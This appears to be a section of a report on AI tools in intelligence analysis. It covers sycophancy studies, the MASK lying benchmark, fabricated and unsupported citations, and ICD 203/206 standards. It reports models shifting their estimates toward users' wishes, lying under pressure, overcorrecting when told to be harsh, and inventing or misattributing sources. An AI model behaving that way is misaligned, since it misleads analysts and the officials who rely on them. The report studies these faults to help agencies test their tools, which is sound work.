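The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

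In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

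Before release, the update did well on standard tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Some of its expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but managers went with the users' verdict, a decision the company later called wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to block a launch over such behaviour even when user figures looked good.

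An intelligence agency could repeat the mistake on a smaller scale by letting analysts try two tools for a month and buying the one they rated higher. Fine-tuning a tool on analysts' ratings of answers to their own questions, collected with a thumbs-up button for example, might be worse. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because a rater who holds the mistaken belief in the question will see a correction as an error.

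### Measurements in analytic settings

No public test of sycophancy seems to have used intelligence reporting or intelligence analysts. The closest comes from business research. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others. They built the true answer into the data by making prices rise 7% to 10% in three departments and not at all in three others, for an average rise of 4.17% by the end. They then asked 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to analyse the data, using three wordings. One was a request to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" and "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices".

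The user's wish often changed the finding across 2,160 runs, which included a version that relabelled the hospitals as shops. Models that were more accurate under the neutral wording often shifted more. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply when the user hoped for no effect. Allen and Peterson measure the shift as the share of the neutral estimate that disappears under pressure, so a drop from 2% to 0.5% would count as a three-quarters loss. They suggest that being able to see several reasonable ways to analyse data, and to pick up on a user's hints, may make a model both more accurate and easier to sway.

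Fourteen models is a small sample, and newer models may behave differently. "I want to show" could also be read as a request for advocacy. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful assistant could have presented the results kindly without changing the numbers. Their reply seems right for intelligence work, where an analyst who types "help me show that the militia is running out of ammunition" may pass the resulting estimate to a customer who never sees the prompt. The result also matters when agencies buy tools, since the most capable model might be easier to lead.

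Most other tests count how often a model abandons a correct answer, so they miss smaller shifts. Suppose a model gives 80% to the right option and 10% to a wrong one, odds of 8 to 1. If the user's guess cuts those odds to 2 to 1, the model still picks the right option and the test records no change, but a customer reading the probabilities would see a very different assessment. Yao and colleagues avoid this by reading each option's probability directly from the model, before and after adding a sentence in which the user names an answer. In some versions the user is quite sure of the answer, in others he only hopes it is right, and in one he says he picked it at random. The last version would be a useful control for an agency, because a random pick contains no evidence. Any shift towards it, beyond the effect of mentioning the option, is a fault.

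The study also compared answers that a model held firmly with answers it held loosely. When the user objected and named an alternative, most of the fully trained models gave up both kinds about equally often. A model weighing the objection as evidence would have kept more of the firm ones.

Sycophancy can also depend on the language of the conversation. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports how often three models abandoned correct answers under pressure. On one set of questions, Qwen did so 64% of the time in English and 10% in Japanese, although it was more accurate in English. Llama did so between 47% and 73% of the time, most often in Russian, while the GPT model mostly kept its correct answers. An agency that tested a tool only in English could badly misjudge how it behaves when linguists use it in other languages.

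Small changes in the test can also affect the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. It also cites work in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when the user asked something instead of asserting it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) warns that tests which give the user an invented biography may confuse personalisation with sycophancy. A vendor's single sycophancy score therefore means little unless the buyer can see the prompts used to produce it, and preferably replace them with prompts that analysts would really type.

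### Tests of whether models lie under pressure

A sycophancy test can show that a model's answer changed, but not whether the model asserted something it did not believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to measure this. An evaluator gives the model a prompt that pressures it to state a falsehood, and separately asks it about the same fact three times without pressure. The evaluator records a lie if the unpressured answers show a consistent belief that the pressured statement contradicts, and an evasion if the model avoids the point. The benchmark scores accuracy separately, so a model that sincerely repeats a mistake counts as honest but inaccurate.

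Marsh, the analyst, predicted a mobilisation only because his customer expected one. MASK could detect the same behaviour in an AI tool, because an evaluator can ask the tool again without involving the customer.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK as having more than 1,500 examples in six categories, and reports that even leading models of the time readily lied under pressure. Some categories are less relevant to intelligence work because the user asks the model to continue a draft containing falsehoods or to write disinformation. A model that complies is arguably following an order from a user who knows the truth. The category closest to an agency's problem gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something different. For example, a contractor might set up a tool with the information that a satellite is months behind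 schedule and an instruction to keep visiting officials confident. An official then asks whether the satellite is on time.

MASK has two gaps from an agency's point of view. It does not count evasion as lying, so a tool could improve its honesty score by evading more questions. That would make it less useful for intelligence work, where ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. And if training has biased a model's views on some subject, its answers will be biased both with and without pressure, so they will match and the model will be scored as honest.

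### Tailoring the question without tailoring the answer

Tradecraft standard e(5) requires products to address issues that matter to the customer, including factors that affect "opportunities for action". A tool that gave every customer the same page would fail this standard. A tool can meet the standard and remain independent as long as it answers the customer's questions according to the evidence.

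If rebels may soon close a port, a treasury official needs to know about insurance and grain prices, and a naval commander needs to know which other harbours can take his ships. An AI tool should write them different reports, perhaps varying the length and vocabulary. But if it tells the official that the port has a 30% chance of closing within a month, it must tell the commander the same, even if he has said he thinks the rebels are finished.

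*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a similar boundary. It treats a response as sycophantic when the user gives a cue, the model moves towards it, and the quality of the reasoning suffers as a result. Warmth, politeness, real agreement and changing an answer in response to new evidence are not sycophantic by themselves.

The selection of evidence is the hardest part to check. A tool could leave the 30% estimate unchanged and still mislead the commander by filling his page with accurate accounts of rebel defeats, because he has shown an interest in them. The treasury official's page, built from the same reports, might describe mostly rebel advances. A reviewer could miss this if she saw only one page, but she could compare the two and check whether the strongest evidence on each side appears in both. She could also give each page to a reader who knows nothing else about the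 port and ask for the chance of closure. If the readers' estimates differ widely, the tool's choice of evidence has changed how likely closure seems, even though its wording has not.

Customers may also openly ask for one side of an argument. A minister who favours sanctions can properly ask how they might be made to work, and the tool should tell her. It should also give her the same estimate of their chances of success that it would give a minister who opposes them. A similar distinction between a customer's work and her opinions could guide what a tool remembers. Storing that a customer covers energy is useful, but storing that she considers sanctions useless makes the tool more likely to agree with her, as OpenAI's experience with memory suggests.

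### Remedies and the opposite fault

The easiest remedy is to ask a neutral question. Allen and Peterson recommend asking what the evidence supports, and also running the analysis with wordings that favour each side to check whether the conclusion changes. An agency could build this into its tools by having the software submit the question without the analyst's opinion and record the model's answer before she can argue with it. She could still persuade the model to abandon a correct answer, but the original would remain on record.

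Developers can change the training instead. Sharma and colleagues made the Claude 2 scoring program less sycophantic by adding a user's request for truthful answers to the start of every conversation it scored. This helped somewhat, but a perfect scorer would have done far better. On the hardest misconceptions, when the ordinary scorer chose the best of 4,096 deliberately sycophantic answers, its choice was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a perfect scorer.

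Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. In the example above, a one-point penalty would cancel the one-point advantage, and the model would endorse the mistake 30% of the time, as it did before training. Their proof covers only an idealised case, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty does not address sycophancy the model had before this training, which may be most of it if Yang and colleagues are right. They argue for cleaning up the data at every stage of training, though they have not yet shown that this works. They also found a pattern of internal activity in each of the three families that researchers can turn up or down to make the model more or less sycophantic. An agency could try that with an open model run on its own computers,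 but it would need the vendor's help with a closed one.

The penalty also requires a way to recognise false beliefs. If a developer penalised all agreement, the model would learn to contradict users who were right. The contrarian tool in the table is exactly as uninformative as the flattering one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore uses a grader that first marks whether the user's claim is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is, so it can tell proper agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting.

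Users can produce the opposite fault by asking a model to be tough. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) had a model write reports from four fixed summaries of research results under four sets of instructions, with 30 runs of each combination. Another model judged whether each report got the facts right. The table shows how often the reports misstated the results.

| What the data showed | Neutral request | "Completely honest" request | Asked for the most positive case | Asked to be brutally critical |
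|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large enough sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

When the user asked for brutal criticism, the model dismissed a real effect in 29 of 30 reports. It found reasons to distrust a sound result, such as the sample size or findings it considered suspiciously consistent, but did not invent a null result. The instructions told it to look only for weaknesses, so it was partly doing as asked, but they did not ask for a wrong conclusion. An analyst who worries about flattery and asks her tool to criticise her draft harshly might get the same treatment and drop a correct judgement.

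The 100% in the bottom row is odder because, when asked to find good news in too little data, the model usually avoided claiming an effect but overcorrected by reporting confidently that there was none. The "completely honest" request did not clearly improve on the neutral one, which already left almost no room for improvement. The difference between them in the bottom row, four reports against one, could easily be chance. Balani and Panda do not name the model and used only four summaries, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other tools.

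The instructions changed the reports' tone more easily than their facts. For every kind of data, the critical instruction made the tone more negative in at least 83% of reports, even where the conclusion stayed correct. To a busy customer, this may matter nearly as much as a wrong conclusion, because a sound judgement surrounded by misgivings can read like a weak one.

A test for an agency's tools should therefore use cases with known answers, where the user's stated view is right in half and wrong in the other half. A flattering tool would do well when the user is right and badly when the user is wrong, and a contrarian tool would do the reverse. A tool that can tell whether the user is right would score about equally on both halves.

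## Sourcing rules and invented facts

An AI tool can be unswayed by its user's hopes and still make up its evidence. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence unit asks how anyone could verify that a language model complies with ICD 203 when its sources may be "wholly fabricated". The unit points out that nobody would trust a human analyst who made up sources. It is still interested in the tools because they can quickly summarise what the agencies know about a topic.

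Human analysts have worked under written sourcing rules since 2007. The details behind tradecraft standard e(1) are in ICD 206.

### What ICD 206 requires

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) applies to the types of product that each agency designates as covered. The Federation of American Scientists dates the current version to 22 January 2015. An analyst writing a covered product must add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly, or whenever a judgement, estimate, alternative view or confidence level depends on one. The analyst may therefore mention a background fact in passing without a note, unless it supports a judgement.

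The endnote gives the originator, the date, and an identifier precise enough for a reader to retrieve the document. It should point to the most original source that presents the information in usable form. An analyst who learns from an AI tool that a bridge is closed should therefore cite the report the tool found, not the tool.

The analyst then adds a "source descriptor" to tell the reader how far to trust the source. She chooses which of the factors in e(1) to mention, which include the age of the information and the source's access, motive and possible deception. For intelligence reports, she must take the descriptor from the report itself, and must flag and justify any substantial change. An AI tool could easily break this rule, because models tend to paraphrase. If a report describes a man who heard something from a relative and the tool calls him "a source with access", it has made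 him sound more credible without flagging the change.

ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement that assesses the sources together, including which ones matter most and where they corroborate or contradict one another.

Agencies remove the sourcing from products meant for public release, and in a crisis they can send out a product without it if they reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days. They must keep a record of any source that might change or disappear, such as a web page or the transcript of a chat session, for at least a year. That wording also fits a session with a chatbot, though the drafters presumably had chats between people in mind. ICS 206-01, the December 2024 standard on citing public and commercial data, tells analysts how to document their use of an AI tool, according to Pangea Research, a private firm.

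### How an AI tool finds and cites sources

Developers often let a language model search a collection of documents before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An analyst might ask such a tool whether a brigade near a border is about to move.

The tool first retrieves passages that resemble the question in wording or meaning. It may miss a report that uses the brigade's nickname, and it cannot find one that isn't in the collection.

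A model can read only a limited amount at once, so the software then selects, for example, the ten best matches out of two hundred. It usually ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, which has little to do with how reliable they are. If the question is about the brigade moving, the software will rank passages about movement above a note that the brigade's officers have booked holidays. Cutting reports into passages can also separate a claim from the paragraph that describes who made it.

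Next, the model drafts an answer. It is supposed to use the selected passages, but it may fill a gap with whatever seems likely from its training. Finally, the tool adds citations. It can attach a real reference to the wrong sentence or produce one that matches no document.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source research tools on 20 tasks to find where errors enter. Each tool passes material through several component programs, and the researchers checked samples of each component's output against its input. Components that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the samples. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of sentences, and the one that wrote research notes did so in 71%. These mistakes include missing citations as well as invented content.

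About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began in the component that assembled them. Another tool, MS-Agent, sometimes cited the identification numbers of its own notes instead of the source documents, so readers could not trace those citations to the evidence.

Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's assembling component short extracts from the original documents instead of the research notes. On 50 tasks, the share of claims with a supporting citation rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Simply telling the component not to use uncited information worked about as well. The standard errors on these figures are three to four points, so some of the gain could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that an agency should have its tools show analysts extracts from reports rather than summaries of summaries.

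### Four faults in one short report

Suppose the files on the brigade contain an agent's report of 3 March, a satellite imagery report of 5 March and an intercepted call of 6 March. The tool writes:

> The brigade will probably move within a week. Forty trucks at its base are loaded with ammunition (imagery report, 5 March). An agent reports that the commander has received orders to move (agent report, 3 March). An intercepted call confirms the date (intercept report, 8 March).

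This looks well sourced, but it contains four different faults.

| Fault | In this report | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A source that does not exist | The files contain no intercept report of 8 March | Look up the reference |
| A real source that does not support the claim | The image shows forty covered trucks but not what is in them | Read the imagery report beside the sentence |
| A correct summary of an unreliable source | The agent did report the orders, but he heard about them from a cousin, and the agency pays him per report | Read the source descriptor |
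| Omission of contrary reporting | In the call of 6 March, a staff officer approves two weeks' leave for half the brigade | Search the files for evidence against a move |

Software can look up every reference with almost no effort. But if it only deleted the invented intercept, the report would look cleaner and its conclusion would be just as weak. A reader still has to compare the sentence about the trucks with its source, and can check the agent only with a source descriptor, which the tool may have dropped during selection.

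The omission is the hardest to find because nothing in the text points to the missing call, so a reviewer could confirm every citation and never learn of it. ICD 206 mainly governs the sources an analyst uses, so the omission falls under rule e(6), which covers contrary information.

A better version would be: "Forty covered trucks are at the brigade's base, with unknown loads (5 March). An agent reports second-hand that the brigade has orders to move (3 March), but half the brigade has leave for the next two weeks (6 March)." The prediction that the brigade will move within a week no longer follows from this evidence.

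Only the intercept and the ammunition are confabulation, since the tool made them up. The sentence about the agent is true, like an analyst's accurate summary of Curveball's claims, but either can still mislead readers about how reliable the original report is.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper with three OpenAI researchers among its four authors, offers an explanation for invented facts. It describes asking an open model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

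Some of this comes from learning to predict text. A model can learn spelling because the same patterns recur everywhere, but a birthday has no pattern. If it appears once in the training text, the model has very little to go on. The paper shows that writing only true statements is at least as hard as sorting true statements from false ones, and derives an approximate lower bound:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

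The sorting test uses an even mixture of valid statements and errors, so a model that guessed at random would be wrong half the time when sorting and almost always wrong when writing. For facts without a pattern, according to the paper, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model can be expected to invent at least 20% of birthdays at this stage. Like birthdays, the serial numbers of intelligence reports largely lack a pattern.

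Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. They reviewed ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers compete on such tests, where a model that guesses when unsure will rank above an otherwise identical model that doesn't.

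Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question and deduct *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 80%, the deduction is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 points. A model that has a chance *p* of being right can then expect to score:

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4 = 5*p* − 4

This is zero at exactly 80%, so answering pays only above that level. At 60% confidence the expected score is −1, and the model should stay silent. At 90% it is +0.5. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same 60% guess would be worth +0.6. (For a 75% threshold, the paper prints a deduction of 2 points, but its formula gives 3.)

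The argument shows that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but not how much of today's confabulation results from it. The paper supports this claim with a short proof and the review of tests, not an experiment that trains the same model under both scoring rules. Developers also have other reasons to reduce confabulation, such as keeping their customers. Searching documents helps by making a right answer more likely, but when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores better than admitting ignorance.

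An agency that scores its own tools could set the threshold according to the harm an error would do. For a report's serial number, 99% seems reasonable, which means deducting 99 points for an invented one. The same rule would suit forecasts poorly, because under e(8) a tool that estimates a 60% chance of an attack should report that estimate, not withhold it.

### How often tools get their sources wrong

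Public measurements of confabulation in intelligence work are scarce. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies on or related to AI for open-source intelligence, which draws on public or commercially available information. More than twenty of the studies named confabulation as a concern, but only one, by Allam, measured it in a complete system on intelligence tasks. (IARPA's BENGAL programme, which studies weaknesses in language models, may eventually add to this.)

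Other evidence comes from general and scientific research. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often models give accurate references to medical papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checks whether the web addresses in AI answers work or ever existed. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether cited pages support the statements attached to them.

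| Source | Task | Sample | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* | Give biomedical references | 26 models, including five released in 2026 | 35.3% of the 2026 models' responses fabricated |
| Rao and colleagues | Answer research questions with web citations | 10 systems, 100 questions, about 23,300 addresses | 3.0% to 13.3% of addresses apparently never existed |
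| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Answer debate and expert questions | 9 systems, 303 questions | About 21% to 69% of citations did not support the statement |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Write research reports | 3 systems, 20 tasks | 41%, 72% and 93% of claims lacked a supporting citation |
| Allam, as reported by Palmieri and colleagues | Open-source intelligence tasks | 1 system, private dataset | 4% confabulation |

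These rates measure different things, so the 4% does not mean that intelligence tools are more reliable than medical ones. Allam's system had the advantage of searching a collection curated for the purpose, and it failed to complete 11% of its tasks.

The rate of invented medical references ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models. The models rarely repeated known fakes, so a blacklist would catch few of the invented references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half the time. An agency may want a model that declines that often, though a low rate can be misleading if the total includes refusals. For example, if a model fabricates 10% of all its responses but answers only half the questions, a fifth of its answers are fabricated.

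Fabricated references seem to be more common on obscure subjects. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study of GPT-4o, an older model, that found fabrication rates of 28% to 29% for references on less familiar mental disorders and 6% for major depression. This fits the argument about facts that appear only once. It is also a problem for analysts, who often ask about people and places that few others have written about.

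Invented web addresses are easier to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that checks whether an address works, and had them answer 435 questions. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the program but kept proposing addresses that had already failed. The check should be more reliable in an agency's own document system, which has a full list of the agency's reports. The web archive that the researchers used is incomplete, so some of the addresses they counted as invented may once have worked.

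A working link can still lead to a page that does not support the claim. In Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' audit, the best system, GPT-5's deep research mode, got 79.1% of its citations right. At that rate, if errors were independent, an answer with ten citations would have all of them right only about 10% of the time (0.791^10). The data are from August 2025, and newer tools may well do better. The audit used another model to judge whether each page supported each statement, and its judgments agreed only moderately with those of human checkers.

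The weakest tool that Hirsch and colleagues tested tended to attach invented, precise statistics to real sources. They suspect this was because it ran on a much smaller model than the others did. An agency that runs a small open model on its own computers should therefore test that model rather than rely on results for a larger one.

None of these error rates covers deliberate deception. According to Palmieri and colleagues, developers have tested AI agents for open-source intelligence only on material they assumed to be genuine. Their survey describes an experiment in which researchers used GPT-2, a modest model by today's standards, to write fake cyber threat reports. Ten professional threat hunters judged the fakes genuine about as often as the real reports. A tool that found one of these fakes, summarised it correctly and cited it would pass every test in the table.

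Real sources can also contain made-up information that nobody planted. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites work by Topaz and colleagues, who found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. Only about one in 900 of the papers they searched was affected, but the problem has grown since 2023. A tool that copies a reference from a real paper could pass on a fake.

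The best evidence on omission comes from the 168 debate questions in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' audit. Many lean to one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The researchers called an answer one-sided unless it included statements both for and against. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of these questions, even though its citations were the most accurate. Microsoft's Copilot did so 94.8% of the time in its "Think Deeper" mode. The test partly measures sycophancy, since the question hints at the answer. It is also fairly crude, because one sentence for the other side is enough to pass. But it shows that a tool can cite well and still leave out one side of the argument.

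### What citations cannot prove

Several citations may lead back to one source, and counting them won't show whether they do. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds that a weapons plant exists, then reads four reports, each three times as likely to appear if the plant exists as if it doesn't. If the reports are independent, her odds rise to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1, which is about 99%. If all four repeat the same man's story, her odds rise only to 3 to 1, or 75%.

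Much the same problem arose with Curveball, and it is a good reason for ICD 206's preference for original sources. An AI tool could help by grouping reports that share an origin, but it would need access to the original source's identity, which agencies often hide to protect the source.

A citation also doesn't prove that the model got the claim from the source. The model may have written the claim from its training and found a reference afterwards. If the reference supports the claim, this may do little harm when the claim is a plain fact, but for a judgement it raises the harder problem of faithful reasoning, which is whether a stated explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

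Claims of absence are also hard to source, because a statement such as "No reporting suggests that the brigade will attack" has no document to cite. Its value depends on what the tool searched, so the tool should record the collections, search terms and date range it used. Without that record, a reader cannot tell whether no such reporting exists or the search missed it.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research tools link every key claim to specific evidence, show contradictions openly and make checking easy. If an analyst needs three minutes to open and read each source, a page with twenty citations takes an hour to verify, and under a deadline she will probably leave most of them unchecked. A tool that displays the supporting sentence beside each claim could cut this to a few minutes, though she would sometimes still need the surrounding text to see whether the extract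 is fair.

A tool can show contradictions only if it has found them. An agency could test this by adding a few contrary reports to a practice collection, asking ordinary questions and counting how many of the planted reports the answers mention. If an answer omits one, the agency can check whether the search returned it. If so, the model left out evidence it was given. Otherwise, the search needs fixing, and a better model would make little difference.

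## Stating how likely and how sure

An AI tool can cite every report correctly and still mislead its reader about what the reports imply together. Suppose a draft on the brigade accurately sources the covered trucks, the second-hand orders and the two weeks' leave. The customer still wants to know whether the brigade will move. Rule e(2), on uncertainty, requires an estimate and specifies the words analysts may use for it.

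### The seven bands

ODNI gives analysts two sets of seven terms and ties each pair of terms to a range of percentages.

| Chance | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
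| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts are supposed to use one set of terms throughout. If a product mixes the sets, it must include a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing. Otherwise a reader might think that "probable" in one paragraph is stronger than "likely" in the next.

Neighbouring bands share an endpoint, so a 20% chance could be "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The bands also differ in width. "Likely" runs from 55% to 80%, or from odds of about 1.2 to 1 up to 4 to 1. "Almost no chance" covers both 1% and 5%, a fivefold difference that would matter to anyone planning for a nuclear accident, and there is no term for one chance in a thousand.

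A tool can follow this rule more easily than most of the others, since it can store each estimate as a number and print the matching term. Summaries are harder, because a model that paraphrases may accidentally change the estimate by turning "roughly even chance" into "may", or "likely" into "is expected to". A simple program could check that the summary keeps each probability term from the original.

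### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the chance that something will happen. Confidence is how sure the analyst is of the basis for that estimate, including the sources, the reasoning and the analyst's own knowledge of the subject.

Suppose one militia commander has kept 60 of 100 truces, and another has kept 3 of 5. With nothing else to go on, an analyst might give each a 60% chance of keeping the next one. If both then break their next truce, the first commander's record falls to 59% and the second's to 50%. The estimates were equal, but the first deserved more confidence because one new fact could hardly change it.

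ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. This breaks the rule:

> We have low confidence that the commander will probably keep the truce.

This follows it:

> The commander will probably keep the truce. We have low confidence in this judgement because he has signed only five before.

A hurried reader of the first version could take "low confidence" to mean that the truce will probably fail. With "high confidence", the same reader would make the opposite mistake and take "probably" to mean "almost certainly". The second version also leaves room to give the reason.

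The rule came from senior readers' complaints about confusing statements of confidence, according to a 2019 research paper released five years later (National Intelligence University, 2024). In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told the writers of the President's Daily Brief and of National Intelligence Council products to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements. The 2015 version of ICD 203 extended this to every agency.

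It did not end the confusion. ICD 203 does not define high, moderate or low confidence, and National Intelligence University found that agencies used different criteria for them and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". The paper also points out that much the same evidence determines both measures, so they cannot be fully independent. It gives the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow and then expresses low confidence, which it calls nonsensical. Weak evidence cannot justify a 95% chance of an invasion. (It can seem to justify a 95% chance of no invasion, since countries rarely invade each other on any given day, but then the historical record is the real basis, and a strong one.)

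AI tools add to the confusion, because AI researchers usually use "confidence" to mean the probability that a model's answer is right. If an analyst asks a tool whether a general will defect and it replies "No, 70% confident", it has given a 30% likelihood of defection and no information about its sources. An analyst who turned this into "moderate confidence" would be reporting something the tool never assessed.

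A tool could help analysts judge their confidence, in the ICD 203 sense, by removing each report in turn and estimating the probability again. If the estimated chance of defection falls from 70% to 35% without one agent's report, the analyst knows how much the estimate depends on that agent and can tell the customer. This would probably have shown how much the case on Iraq's mobile laboratories depended on Curveball.

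### Whether readers understand the words

In March 1951, a National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent what odds this meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he gave his personal odds as about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

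Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant by the wording. Their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20. They had argued over the text of the estimate, their office's twenty-ninth, and approved it even though they interpreted it differently.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster drew up a table of five terms with percentages, such as "probable" for 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at it. Others, whom he called the "poets", thought it gave language a false precision, and he gave up trying to have it printed in every estimate. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed how people understood such terms and found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on the others.

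The bands in ICD 203 descend from Kent's table, and they work only if readers know them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Verbal probabilities* with 924 members of the public. Each person read eight sentences from US intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers meant. One group saw only the words, a second could click a link to the table of bands, a third could hover over the term to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the term.

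| What readers saw | Overlap between their range and the official band | Best estimates inside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link helped little, partly because fewer than half the people given it clicked on it. Those who did used it for about two of the eight sentences. A glossary at the back of a report would probably be no more useful to a busy minister.

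The overlap figures somewhat understate agreement. They divide the part that two ranges share by the whole span they cover, so a reader who thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, scores 10 ÷ 19, or 53%. The calculation also penalises a reader whose range is narrow but lies entirely within the official one. Mandel and Irwin (2021) re-analysed the data with a measure that removes this penalty, in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*. Agreement rose, but the pattern across formats stayed much the same, and they too concluded that the agencies' current methods do not work.

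In a second experiment, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, showed 1,202 people a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave a probability from NATO's five-band scale in words, in words with the numerical range in brackets, or as the range alone. Of those who had seen the full scale, 40% put their best estimate inside the right band when the forecast used words alone, compared with 69% when it gave the range, whether or not it included the words.

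Among readers given only words, the median interpretation of both "likely" and "unlikely" was close to 50%, even though the words have opposite meanings. The forecast said that "half of these civilians" would survive or die, so some readers with no other number to go on may have answered 50%. About 37% of readers in the words-only group answered within one percentage point of 50%, compared with 9% or fewer in the other two groups.

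Neither sample consisted of intelligence customers, who see these terms every week, but this hardly matters because the remedy is so easy. ICD 203 requires the approved terms and does not forbid printing the percentages next to them, so a tool could write "likely (55–80%)" every time. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011. Its analysts resisted at first but got used to it.

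### The British yardstick

Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the official responsible for analytic standards, publishes a similar scale. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives seven bands, with gaps between them.

| British term | Approximate chance | US term for the same range |
|---|---|---|
| remote chance | above 0 to 5% | almost no chance |
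| highly unlikely | 10–20% | very unlikely |
| unlikely | 25–35% | unlikely |
| realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | unlikely up to 45%, then roughly even chance |
| likely or probable | 55–75% | likely |
| highly likely | 80–90% | very likely |
| almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | almost certain |

The gaps mean an analyst never has to choose between two terms for the same number. They also discourage false precision, since someone who thinks the chance is 22% has to decide whether it is nearer 20% or 25%. But the scale has no term for exactly 50%. "Realistic possibility" is also the sort of phrase Kent wanted to ban after Yugoslavia, since his first rule was that nobody should attach an adjective to "possible".

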